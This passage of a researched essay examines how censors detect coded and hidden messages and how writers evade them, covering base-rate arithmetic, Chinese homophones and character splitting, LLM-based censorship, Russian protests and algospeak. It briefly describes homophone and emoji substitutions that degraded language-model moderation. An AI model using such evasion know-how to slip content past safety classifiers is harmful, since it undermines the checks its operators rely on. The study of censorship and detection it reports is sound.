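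A *list of variants* adds "pr0test" and other respellings to the banned words. Few innocent posts contain made-up spellings, but many contain ordinary words that sound like a banned one. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert estimated in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (2015) that blocking the likely sound-alikes of 422 banned terms would wrongly remove about a fifth of the posts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site.

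*Similarity search* compares each new post with posts that staff have already banned. Simple versions find copies with a few words changed. Stronger versions convert each post into a long list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. This can catch "stand on the square until they listen" if staff have banned a similar post. It may also flag a message between friends arranging to meet on the square for dinner.

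A *trained classifier* is a program that learns from thousands of labelled examples which features go with banned posts. It scores each new post, and the observer sets the threshold for flagging one. A lower threshold flags more banned posts but also more innocent ones. The classifier can learn "stroll" once staff have labelled enough examples, but by then the group may have switched to "picnic". Most of the 60 detection methods for stegotext in the survey by Yan and colleagues are trained classifiers, which look for statistical traces that a human reader would not see.

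A *language model given written rules* needs no labelled examples. Staff write an instruction such as "flag posts that encourage people to gather in public, even by hints", and the model applies it to each post. They can change the rule in minutes. They can also show the model the replies, and a reply to the "stroll" post such as "Bring water and a helmet" reveals much about what the post means. This method needs much more computing. If the rules and the post together come to 500 tokens and processing a million tokens costs ten US cents, checking a billion posts a day costs $50,000 a day. A large state or platform can afford that. But the model will probably miss a code that neither the rules, the replies nor its training explains, and take the post about tomatoes literally. According to Yan and colleagues, researchers have only recently begun to use large language models to look for stegotext.

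In *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, expects software that scans private messages for child abuse to make errors at a higher rate when it looks for new images than when it looks for known ones. It expects the rate to be higher still when the software has to judge what a conversation means. Interpreting the "stroll" post requires this last kind of judgement.

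*Human readers* understand irony and local events and can ask a colleague, but they are slow. The Army, Navy and Air Force manual assumed that one examiner could handle about 80 personal letters or 200 cables in an eight-hour shift. At that pace, the US Office of Censorship would have required 12,500 examiners for the million pieces of overseas mail it opened each day in the Second World War. That is close to the 14,462 employees PBS gives for the office. Eighty letters a shift allows six minutes for each, enough time to wonder about an odd phrase. A moderator who reads 50 short posts a minute has just over a second for each.

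*Informants* can tell the observer what "stroll" means and hand over the key to the tomato message. No other method on the list reliably exposes well-made stegotext. But an informant takes time to recruit, knows only one circle, and may invent things to please the police. The observer's job is much easier if the group wants strangers to join, because an officer can join too. The volunteers who run Tor, for example, gave out the addresses of unlisted servers a few at a time, by website and by email, to anyone who asked. By 2011 the Great Firewall had collected the addresses offered through both channels, according to Fifield's *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship* (2017).

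Observers usually combine these methods. The British internet provider BT, for example, used a filter called CleanFeed that first picked out connections to suspicious addresses, then examined the content of only those connections.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose people send 1 billion messages a day and 10,000 of them hide something. An observer has a test that catches 95 per cent of hidden messages and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Both of the test's rates are invented and generous to the observer.

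The test finds 9,500 of the 10,000 hidden messages. It also flags 999,990 innocent messages, which is 0.1 per cent of the other 999,990,000. Only 0.94 per cent of the roughly 1,009,500 flagged messages contain a hidden one. If the observer automatically punishes the sender of every flagged message, it punishes about 105 innocent senders for every guilty one.

The table shows how the result changes if the observer improves one thing at a time.

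| What the observer does | Real hits | False positives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the test as described | 9,500 | 999,990 | 0.9% |
| Catches every hidden message | 10,000 | 999,990 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flags only 1 message in 100,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 49% |
| Tests only 100,000 messages from suspects, of which 1,000 hide something | 950 | 99 | 91% |

Catching more hidden messages hardly reduces the share of flags that are wrong. If one message in 100,000 hides something, and a detector catches all of these but also flags one in 100,000 innocent messages, half its flags will be wrong. The easiest improvement is to test fewer people. The occupation censors tried to read everything that involved anyone on their watch lists, but only a percentage of the rest. Anderson and Petitcolas say the main practical problem for police and intelligence agencies is deciding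 which calls to intercept.

The observer can also have staff review the flagged messages, which takes surprisingly little labor. At 50 posts a minute, the pace Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues assume for an efficient censor, reviewing a million flags would take about 42 eight-hour shifts. Reading all one billion messages would take nearly 42,000 shifts.

Review only helps if the reader can see the hidden meaning. A moderator who knows the town may understand the "stroll" post. But if the test has flagged a million letters about tomatoes and the weather, the moderator can't tell from reading them which 9,500 carry a message. The observer would have to investigate the senders, which would take about 126,000 shifts a day at an hour for each flag.

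The Internet Society similarly calculates that, when private messages are scanned, an error rate of 0.01 per cent over a billion messages means 100,000 extra alerts for people to check. It argues that scanning is not technically feasible if it produces more errors than the police can process. heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* gives the example of two billion WhatsApp messages in envelopes laid end to end. The wrongly flagged envelopes would stretch for almost 400 kilometres and the correctly flagged ones for 399 metres.

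After newspapers reported that terrorists were hiding messages in online images, Provos and Honeyman tested their detector on about 1,500 photographs from one digital camera and got no false positives. They had deliberately kept false positives rare, which meant missing around 60 per cent of the messages that one of the hiding programs produced. They then scanned two million images from eBay and found no hidden messages, but the detector could not detect messages hidden with the newest version of that program. When they scanned a million images from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups, the detector marked about 20,000 as suspicious, according to LinuxSecurity's *Scanning USENET for Steganography*. Unless about one Usenet picture in fifty carried a message, many of those flags were wrong, even though the detector had made no false accusations on the camera photographs.

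An observer can detect disguised traffic much more accurately by collecting evidence over time. In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) studied ways to spot disguised connections to Tor. Even if one connection in a thousand were disguised, more than 94 per cent of the flags from the best existing methods would be false. The researchers then combined the evidence for each server, using over 60 million real connections to more than 600,000 destinations, and found every disguised Tor server with no false positives.

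The same approach could work against people. Someone who hides something in each of twenty messages would get about nineteen flags from the invented test. The chance that an innocent person gets three or more flags in twenty messages is about one in a million if the errors are independent, but they may not be. A poet, or someone writing in a second language, could set off the test repeatedly. A person who hides one message and then stops leaves no series of flags to add up.

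An observer who only wants to frighten people may not care that more than 99 in 100 of the people flagged have done nothing. The invented test flags 95 per cent of hidden messages and 0.1 per cent of innocent ones, so if the police punish every flag, Alice has a strong reason to stop hiding messages. Punishing every flag works less well over time, because someone who sends ten harmless messages a day would be wrongly punished about once every hundred days. People who expect punishment several times a year whatever they do have less to lose by hiding something.

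### Collateral damage

How far an observer goes depends on whom its mistakes hurt. Fifield uses the term *collateral damage* for any harm a censor itself suffers from blocking things it would have preferred to allow. If a censor blocks a hundred other websites along with its target, the collateral damage may or may not be large. Fifield asks whether people in the country visit those sites, whether officials need them for their work, and whether somebody in the censorship bureau is likely to be fired. People use GitHub to share circumvention software, but China has never blocked it for more than a few days. The usual explanation is that the country's programmers can't work without it.

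Under this definition, harm to innocent people counts only when it also harms the observer. A platform that deletes too many harmless posts may lose users and advertisers. In the ByLock cases, the defendants suffered from the courts' mistakes for years before the Turkish government faced any consequences.

Hidden messages therefore need a cover that the observer values. Fifield points out that even a perfect imitation is useless if the censor doesn't mind blocking the thing it imitates. A natural-looking message is much safer on an app that shops and ministries also use than on a small foreign chess forum, which the state can easily block. VPN Gate, a free service that publishes a list of VPN servers, added the addresses of Microsoft's Windows Update servers to its list so that a censor who blocked every address on it would cut the country's computers off from security updates.

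Censors can reduce collateral damage, for instance by promoting a domestic replacement before they block a foreign service. Some accept the damage. Fifield cites an estimate that 81 internet shutdowns in 19 countries in 2015 and 2016 cost $2.4 billion in lost output, or about $30 million each. These shutdowns were temporary, which suggests that even governments willing to accept such losses could not sustain them for long.

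An observer that doesn't mind blocking harmless messages is the hardest to evade, because it can allow only what is on a list of permitted things. Disguising a message as random noise doesn't work against such a censor, though it can get past one that blocks only a list of banned things. Kaptchuk and colleagues expect that a sufficiently repressive state could one day block everything except readable text. Ordinary writing would then be one of the few ways left to disguise a message.

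Such an observer can also ration writing. Under the occupation manual, civilians could not communicate at all while the fighting lasted. Afterward, censors could restrict families to one standard form a month, with 25 freely chosen words. That is enough for two or three sentences, so Alice's method from the prisoners' problem would take about two months to send a single letter of the alphabet.

The idea of collateral damage is more useful for comparing observers than for forecasting what one of them will do. Fifield concedes that censors don't always act rationally and that nobody has yet put good figures on their costs. When a censor blocks a tool that its designers thought would cause too much damage to block, the designers can always say afterwards that they overestimated the damage.

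Even military censors, who answered to no voters in the territory they controlled, had a reason for restraint. According to the manual, severe restrictions that lasted too long would lead people to develop clandestine channels outside the censors' control, and valuable intelligence would be lost.

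## How do people write around state censors, and how do the censors respond?

Unlike the occupation censors, China's censors do not limit how much people write. More than a billion people there use the internet, and they can complain about food prices or bad schools without much trouble. A few subjects are off limits, above all the army's killing of protesters in Beijing on June 4, 1989. People have developed coded language to mention these subjects. Researchers have followed it since about 2010, making China the best-studied case of writers and state censors adapting to each other.

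### Puns, split characters and nicknames

Written Chinese has many thousands of characters, but Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, leaving tone aside, so a writer who can't use a word can nearly always find other characters that sound like it. In the 2000s President Hu Jintao made "harmonious society" an official slogan, and internet users began to joke that the censors had "harmonised" a deleted post. "Harmonious" (*héxié*) differs from "river crab" (*héxiè*) only in the tone of the second syllable, so the river crab came to stand for censorship. The writers needed a substitute because, as Hopkins notes in the magazine *Hypocrite Reader*, nothing looks more suspect to a censor than the word "censorship".

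The "grass mud horse" appeared around 2009. Its name, *cǎo ní mǎ*, sounds like an obscene insult to the listener's mother. Users depicted it as an alpaca and made up a legend in which it defeats the river crab. Readers could laugh at the swear word without caring about politics, or laugh at the censors as well.

Some codes rely on the shapes of characters. Character splitting breaks a character into its parts, so that the surname Li, 李, becomes 木子, "tree" and "child". Players of the game World of Warcraft wrote 目田, literally "eye field", for 自由, "freedom", because the two look almost alike. 目 is 自 without the short stroke on top, and 田 is 由 without the part of the middle stroke that extends above the box. Nicknames rely on association, as when people called Xi Jinping "the crown prince". People also disguise dates with arithmetic. Techdirt's *How May 35th Freedoms Have Blossomed With China's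 Martian Language* (2017) describes how "May 35th" replaced June 4, which is four days after May 31.

Internet users can extend a single pun into a set of related code words. In 2022 people in Henan province protested because local banks had frozen their savings, and censors deleted posts that named the province. According to Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction* (2022), users switched to the similar-sounding *Hélán*, "Holland". They then called the provincial capital "Amsterdam" and the deposits "tulips".

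Chen, Zhang and Wilson, in *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), measured how quickly substitute words spread on Weibo, the microblogging site. They followed about 280,000 users for 44 days and collected 36.5 million posts. Of the 37 topics that trended during the study, 11 had substitute words, and some had as many as five. Some people used a substitute only as satire, such as "Black Cross" for the Red Cross. But on censored topics, the use of substitutes rose steeply within hours of the first deletions.

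Censors soon discover successful code words. By 2014 Chinese platforms were blocking 64 terms for the Tiananmen killings, including versions of "six four" in unusual characters. Censors still purge references to the killings every year, cryptic ones as well as plain ones, according to Index on Censorship's *The memory that refuses to die* (2026).

### How Chinese platforms review a post

Chinese law makes companies liable for what their users post, but the government does not give them a full list of banned words. In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson see a good reason for this, since a company could ignore anything missing from an official list. Each company has to compile its own list, and companies that are unsure what to ban tend to ban too much.

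Software checks every post against the company's list and either blocks it or passes it to a person. Some words are a problem only in combination. A man who worked as a censor for a large search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" was harmless by itself but not next to "Xinjiang". First-line reviewers there inspected more than 10,000 items a day, or about one every three seconds over an eight-hour shift.

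In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) studied which posts human reviewers delete. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, usually before the censors had reached them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. They chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and drew a random sample of 127,283 posts from the 3.7 million they had collected. About 13 per cent of all posts disappeared, most within a day.

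The researchers had sorted the topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but sensitivity explained little. The censors removed 24 per cent of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16 per cent on the least sensitive. The pattern became clear only when the researchers identified the event behind each of 87 sudden surges in discussion. If the event involved a protest, or people who had organised one before, the share of deleted posts rose by an average of 27 percentage points during the surge. For government policies and ordinary news, it fell slightly. During the protests, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as those that attacked it. They also deleted posts about a false rumour in Zhejiang province that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with the state but had sent crowds out to buy salt.

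King and colleagues concluded that the censors aimed to stop people from acting together and mostly tolerated criticism, even when it was harsh. The researchers also thought that clever wording could defeat a keyword filter but not a person reading the post. If they are right, a coded insult to a minister is fairly safe once it has passed the filter, but news of a protest is unsafe however it is worded.

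In a second study, published in *Science* in 2014, the same researchers set up their own social media company in China to ask a software supplier's customer service staff how to censor it. Lantern, which makes circumvention tools and summarises research on censorship, reports that the researchers found automatic filters holding back large numbers of posts on two-thirds of the sites surveyed. The filters judged text poorly, and tens of thousands of people checked the held posts by hand.

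Later researchers have questioned what the deletions reveal about the government. Gueorguiev and Malesky argued in 2019 that the government had itself invited some of the surviving criticism through public consultations. Blake Miller found in internal chat logs from Weibo that the company sometimes disobeyed deletion orders because lively discussion kept users on the site. Gallagher and Miller found in 2021 that when platforms report users to the authorities, an author's influence and the number of reposts matter more than the subject of the post. King and colleagues acknowledge that their 2013 data leave out posts that a filter blocked before publication and posts that people decided not to write.

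These objections weaken the idea that deletions show what the leadership wants more than they weaken the finding that protests set off mass deletion. Some posts may stay up because a company makes money from them.

### The homophone experiment of 2015

If posts go through an automatic filter before a person reviews them, a post with a pun that passes the filter can stay up until that review. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues tried to generate such puns automatically, with too many variants for any blocklist to cover.

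For each character in a banned word, one program finds every character that sounds the same, ignoring tone. It combines these and scores the combinations by how common their characters are, to avoid obscure ones. Then it picks one of the 20 best at random, because if it always gave the same answer, censors would need to ban only one more word. For "government", *zhèngfǔ*, it might return two familiar characters that sound right but mean nothing together. The program also splits words of four or more characters in half, because long strings are so rare in ordinary posts that censors could ban all their sound-alikes with little effect on other posts.

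The researchers took 4,441 censored posts from Freeweibo, a site that republishes deleted Weibo posts, and chose 608 with different combinations of banned words. Using twelve new accounts, they posted each one twice, in its original wording and with the banned words replaced, and checked every minute for 48 hours whether other users could still see each version.

| What happened to the posts | Original wording | With homophones |
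|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Deleted individually | 31 | 177 |
| Vanished with a blocked or frozen account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

Posts disguised with homophones were slightly more likely than the originals to appear on Weibo at all. Among posts that Weibo deleted individually, the disguised ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours, which is the source of the claim that homophones triple a post's life. That comparison leaves out posts that survived and posts removed along with their accounts, so it covers only 31 originals. About 41 per cent of the visible posts in each group had disappeared after two days, so the disguise made no measurable difference to whether a post was gone by then.

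More than half of the originals also stayed up, although censors had removed all of them before. The researchers suggest this may be because their new accounts had no followers, while the original authors had thousands, and because much of the news was old. Both factors make the experiment a mild test of the censors.

In the second half of the study, 22 Chinese speakers hired online read the disguised posts, with three readers for each post. In 605 of the 608 cases, most readers said they had no difficulty with the content, a result other writers quote as "99 per cent understood". But the instructions had told the readers that some words were homophones, a hint that Weibo users don't get. Even with that hint, fewer than 30 per cent of the readings recovered every original word. Readers got the gist from the rest of the post, and those who did not know the events were more likely to be lost.

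The last part of the study estimates how much work homophones would create for censors. The 20 best homophones of a typical banned word appeared, on average, in about 47,000 innocent Weibo posts a day. At 50 posts a minute, one person would need more than 15 hours to check them. Checking the homophones of all 422 banned words in the study would take roughly 830 full-time readers. The researchers considered this a heavy burden, since a real list might contain thousands of words, but it may have been lighter than it looked. By 2019 one Chinese company, ByteDance, had more than 3,000 censors in a single city.

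### Which results still hold?

Homophones gained writers time because filters compared characters rather than sounds. By 2021 both Baidu, a search company, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, were checking for sound-alikes, and Batke and Edelson judge that this largely cancelled the advantage.

Language models have weakened the cost estimate even more. In 2015, a person had to decide whether two odd characters stood for "government" or were next to each other by chance. A model can now do this using the rest of the sentence, as the hired readers did. At the price assumed earlier for checks by a language model, reading all 20 million suspicious posts a day would cost about $1,000. The readers' success also counts against the method now, because if strangers can work out a post from its context, so can a model trained on far more Chinese text than any of them has read.

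Xiao, Hu and colleagues, in *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), replaced words in offensive Chinese posts with homophones and emoji, and the leading language models of the time became much worse at recognising the posts as offensive. Models have improved greatly since then. Well-known puns such as "river crab" and "May 35th" were never much of an obstacle, because models learn from online glossaries that list them, some compiled by the censors' opponents.

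The finding that homophones did not change the final rate of removal still holds. Writers are probably worse off now, because software can do much of the reading that used to take people hours.

Censors who miss the meaning of a post today may understand it next month. Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese who runs *Language Log* with other linguists, wrote in 2022 that the authorities would never be able to cope with the creativity of internet users. Michael Watts, a reader of the blog, replied that catching forbidden speech late is easy, and is enough if penalties follow. Watts asked what someone gains by posting something seditious under their own name if they have to answer for it a week later. His argument seems the stronger one, since Weibo makes users register with their real names.

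### Campaigns, a leaked dataset and 828 million items

Weibo announced a campaign against homophones and "misspelled" words on July 13, 2022. It promised to refine its keyword model, asked users to write standard characters, and invited them to report anyone who didn't. The announcement became a trending topic with over 180 million views. In October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the national internet regulator) and the Ministry of Education began a government campaign to correct irregular language online, including distorted sounds and characters.

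The regulator also checks the companies' work. In 2020 it hired a state research institute to build a system that posts banned material on commercial platforms and records how they react. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the authorities in Beijing have told platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material. The order was part of a campaign against misuses of AI such as impersonation and false information, so it may have little to do with puns. The campaign had removed 5.61 million items by September 2026 and ran alongside rules that require companies to label AI-generated text.

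The best look at the censors' newer tools came from a leak in 2025. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes 300 gigabytes of data containing 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for a language model to sort them into 38 categories, from sports and culture to politically sensitive subjects. According to AINews, a trade news site, the model is also instructed to look for historical analogies and idioms that people use as criticism. One item that TechCrunch examined was a story about the passing of power that used the idiom "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A keyword list could catch this story only by also flagging everyone else who uses the common saying.

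Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that the data were "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates want to use language models for repression. Nobody has established who made the dataset, and it contains no record of how well the resulting model worked or whether any platform used it. It does show that somebody was teaching a model to recognise allusion instead of relying on lists of words. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian think tank ASPI based on procurement documents and job advertisements, found that the Communist Party also encourages private companies to compete to sell such censorship tools.

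On December 1, 2026, Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the Cyberspace Administration, reported in the party journal *Qiushi* that the regulator had run more than 60 special campaigns between 2021 and 2025. Over the same period it removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable information" and took action against 170 million accounts (translated in Cowhig 2026, *PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items*).

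The number of items is smaller than it sounds, averaging about 450,000 a day, or less than half a per cent of the 100 million posts a day that Weibo alone carried in 2013. It is also a poor measure of coded language, because the official phrase is broad enough to cover material such as pornography and false information. It may also exclude what companies delete on their own initiative. The number of accounts is more informative, since a user who loses an account loses every contact and reader they had there.

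### Does repression starve the censor's software?

Some researchers think that repression limits how good censorship models can become. A model that learns to censor needs examples of forbidden speech, and frightened people write few of them because they stay silent or change their words. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social media users, 90.4 per cent of 523 respondents admitted to some self-censorship.

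Margaret Roberts, who worked on the 2013 study, and Eddie Yang showed that censorship affects software trained on censored text. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), they trained one program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another of the same kind on Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two programs linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), they described how data from democracies help train AI that authoritarian states use for repression.

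Yang then tested the idea on censorship itself. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang imitated the way censors train their software, using 10 million Weibo posts scored for political sensitivity by a model that a Chinese social media company uses. Adding more Weibo posts to the training data, even very many more, hardly improved the results. Adding Chinese-language Twitter posts, which discussed the same subjects without censorship, improved them significantly. In a conference abstract, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2025), Yang adds that accuracy fell as repression increased, and most of all during political crises. Neither source gives a number for the loss, so it is unclear whether the censor would miss a few more posts or most of them. Because the scores came from a company's model, the experiment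 may measure how well software copies that model more than how well it matches a human censor.

Language models weaken the argument considerably. Yang's experiment dealt with software that learns from posts already scored by someone. A language model can work from written rules, and it has learned Chinese from an enormous range of text, much of it from outside China, so its training already includes the kind of uncensored data that helped in the experiment. The leaked dataset included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extort money from business owners, which suggests that censors have domestic examples too. That fits King and colleagues' finding that censors leave many complaints alone. But censors still lack examples of what people will say in a crisis that hasn't happened yet.

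In *Authoritarianism could poison AI* (2024), Yang argues that changes in algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough to solve this problem. Some evidence from the censorship industry supports him. In *AI-tocracy* (2025), Cao, Li and Yue tested an automatic censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a notable gap between its decisions and those of human censors. They found that its main strength was sorting information and profiling users on a large scale, so such a system can miss a pun and still record who keeps writing strange sentences.

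Chinese companies also kept hiring people as censors, posting more than 1.7 million advertisements for censorship jobs between 2015 and 2022. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) found that people still did a large part of the work despite automation. The advertisement count stops in the year ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how language models have affected those jobs since.

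In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) urges Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, because puns posted there would teach the censors' software the codes that people use at home. But in Yang's experiment, uncensored Twitter posts improved the software. Law replies, in effect, that political talk abroad differs too much from talk inside China to help censors much, and cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias. Both can be right if foreign posts improve the software but not enough to make it good. In that case, plain posts abroad would still help the censors, though less than puns would.

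A model can judge sentences that nobody has written before, so Law's further claim that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read goes too far. The claim holds best in the first hours of a new event, when a word has just acquired a second meaning that only the people involved know. The data problem probably now only delays censors until they learn the new meaning.

### Russia: asterisks and a dried fish

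In Russia, the police have often been the most important observers of coded protest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its media regulator told news outlets not to call the invasion a war, and a week after the invasion Russia made it an offence to "discredit" the armed forces. Protesters responded by leaving the words out. In March 2022 a man stood near the Kremlin holding a sheet of paper with only eight asterisks, three and then five, matching the letters of *Net voine*, "No to war". A Moscow court fined him 50,000 roubles.

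A woman in the Siberian city of Tyumen chalked the same slogan on the pavement that autumn, with three letters of the second word missing. She told the court that she had meant *voble*, from *vobla*, a dried fish that she disliked. That word fits the gaps exactly, and the judge closed the case. "No to vobla" became a national joke. The police appealed, and a court later fined her.

Whether a writer can deny a hidden meaning depends on who judges the denial. Strauss relied on a censor who had to prove what an odd passage meant, and the woman in Tyumen faced that kind of censor for a few weeks. Russian regulators are also automating their searches. In early 2023 they introduced Oculus, which they said could check more than 200,000 images a day for banned text and symbols.

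### What obscurity costs the writer

Each new disguise also shuts out some readers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Tricking China's Censors*, Jason Q. Ng, who studied Chinese censorship at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that censorship pushes activists towards ever more obscure language, which cuts them off from the people they hope to reach. He says that wordplay can help people organise only if it attracts young people first and then teaches them what the censors have hidden.

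The homophone experiment gives some support to this. Of the three posts that confused most of their readers, two were about news from 2013 and had every important word replaced with a homophone. Only readers who already knew the story could work out the original words, and the writer presumably most wanted to inform those who didn't.

On the other side, Chen and colleagues found that Weibo users discussed censored topics more actively than uncensored ones. This doesn't settle the matter, because censors concentrate on whatever excites people. The study's measure also covers people who were already talking, whereas Ng worries about those who never joined in. The grass mud horse reached a huge public because it was funny and its message was simple enough to survive retelling. People could use it to mock censorship but not to explain what had happened in Beijing in 1989.

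When a coded post gets no replies, the writer can't tell whether readers missed the point or never saw it, because platforms can hide posts without saying so. In 2012, Weibo began hiding some banned posts from everyone except the people who wrote them, and in 2016 WeChat stopped telling users when it blocked their messages. Testing a filter can also seem risky. Lantern summarises a 2026 interview study of Chinese fan-fiction writers, one of whom stopped testing what a platform's filter would accept after coming to believe that the software was learning to recognise their work. The writer was afraid of "feeding the AI".

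Some codes reach nearly everyone. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid rules by holding up blank sheets of paper. Passers-by understood the sheets because they already knew what the protesters were not allowed to write. But the sheets could not convey new information, such as where to meet the next day.

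## Why do people speak in code on commercial platforms?

An American who writes "unalive" instead of "kill" on TikTok, the short-video app, risks losing a video or at worst an account, whereas the Chinese protesters who held up blank paper risked arrest. Coded language used to get past a platform's automated moderation is usually called *algospeak*. The term became widely known in April 2022 through a *Washington Post* article, quoted in Language Log's *Algospeak*, whose examples include "SA" for sexual assault and "spicy eggplant" for a vibrator. The writers want everybody except the software to understand them, so most of their codes are easy to guess, like the homophones on Weibo.

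### Guessing at the rules

A platform can delete posts and close accounts. It can also show a post to fewer people without telling the author, which users call *shadowbanning*. YouTube can withhold advertising and the income the author earns from it. Authors on other platforms also lose money when fewer people see their posts, because sponsors pay for views.

Daniel Klug, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and two co-authors interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the summer of 2022. They recruited the creators by searching the app for 70 known algospeak terms, so they heard only from people who already wrote this way. Most of the creators thought TikTok's software scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for particular words, and several believed it also checked the audio. One sex educator whispered words like "vulva". Others added the label "fake body" to videos of themselves in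 light clothing so that the software would not classify the videos as nudity. A creator who taught about sexual assault said TikTok had removed one video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment".

The creators complained that moderation ignored context and seemed random, and that it affected Black, gay and disabled people most while leaving up much worse material. They also saw moderation adapt. "The platform learns," Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, and a spelling like "b00bs" does not work for long. Several creators found that new words such as "unalive" lasted longer than existing words with symbols in them.

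Platforms publish general rules but few details of how they enforce them, partly because the details would help spammers and abusers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compares this to a boss who won't tell an employee what their duties are in case the employee uses the information to fake good work.

People who have to guess at rules can easily convince themselves that they guessed right. Suppose one video in five flops at random. A creator says "suicide" in a video that flops, then posts it again with "unalive", and it does well. The second version would have had a four in five chance of doing well even if the word made no difference. One of the interviewed creators said TikTok hid a video about gay and trans people ten times and showed it normally only on the eleventh attempt, which used a lot of algospeak. Ten failures in a row are hard to attribute to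 chance, but posting the same video repeatedly may itself have counted against it.

### Which words do platforms penalise?

*The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), an article republished by The Star, reports that YouTube, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and TikTok all denied to the BBC that they suppress posts over forbidden words. A YouTube spokesman said the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words" and that context matters.

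Some penalties are nevertheless well documented. Under YouTube's published advertising guidelines, a video can lose its advertisements for strong swearing in its title. In 2022 German public broadcasters tested about a hundred words in TikTok comments and found that roughly a fifth, including "gay" and "Auschwitz", stopped a comment from appearing to others. Meta had a rule about a single Arabic word, discussed below. Leaked TikTok instructions from 2019 and 2020 told moderators to limit the reach of disabled, fat or poor-looking people, although that penalty was for how people looked, not what they wrote.

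The evidence on "kill" and "dead" is much weaker. It consists mostly of creators' own experience, and news organisations use both words on the same platforms every day. When Klug and his co-authors searched TikTok for "kermit sewer slide", a distortion of "commit suicide", they got a helpline number instead of videos. So TikTok was watching for words about suicide, including coded ones, but this doesn't show that it punished people for using them. One of the creators they interviewed had discussed abortion openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code. According to PBS's *Is Social Media Censorship Unaliving Language*, creators pass on guesses about banned words, and people sometimes censor themselves when they don't need to.

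A platform can really be penalizing posts on a topic even when a particular word is not the cause. It might limit videos about suicide because viewers report them or advertisers avoid them, and changing one word in the caption would then do little.

### Suicide, sex and sexual assault

Sex educators and survivors of assault have the strongest everyday reason to use algospeak, because they discuss the same subjects as pornographers and abusers, and a crude filter cannot distinguish them from those groups.

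Coded words can also harm readers. When people online discussed a rape case at Cornell University in 2026, many wrote "grape" or used the grape emoji. Anil Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, points out that this defeats the filters users set up for themselves. A survivor who has blocked posts containing "rape" will still see posts about "grape". Dash, a technology writer, accepts content warnings and gentler words for painful subjects, but objects when people choose those words out of fear of a penalty that may not exist. Grierson (2026), in *Say what?*, a column in a student newspaper, adds that the substitutes trivialise serious subjects.

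The creators might answer that a slightly silly video about assault helps more people than a serious one that nobody sees. That is a good answer if nobody would have seen the plainly worded version, but the creators can't find out whether that is true.

### Political speech

Palestinians and their supporters had better evidence that a platform was restricting their posts. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Instagram hid search results for #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. BSR, a consultancy Meta hired to review its conduct, reported in 2022 that a contractor's employee had taken terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and had added the mosque's name to a list of blocked hashtags. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly acted against Arabic posts more often than Hebrew ones, and that Meta had software to detect hostile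 speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. It found no sign that Meta intended the bias.

Meta removed posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous people, because it counted the word as praise. According to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions, this word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. In 2024 the Board asked Meta to end the blanket rule, since Arabic speakers also use the word for people who die in accidents or as victims of crime, and Meta agreed.

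Some Arabic speakers had meanwhile begun leaving out the dots that distinguish many Arabic letters, as in the earliest manuscripts. Practised readers can understand text without the dots, but the software of the time often could not process it. Other people posted a watermelon, which has the colours of the Palestinian flag.

Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases in which Meta had removed or suppressed posts in October and November 2023, and judged that 1,049 of them involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Because Human Rights Watch had asked users to send in their cases, the ratio does not show how Meta treated the two sides, but the cases do show that Meta wrongly removed or suppressed peaceful posts at least a thousand times in two months.

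In the United States, there is less evidence that platforms hide posts. During 2025, people who opposed immigration raids posted about a "music festival" when they meant a protest, although nobody had produced good evidence that platforms were hiding posts about the protests. The posts probably spread partly because people liked being in on the joke.

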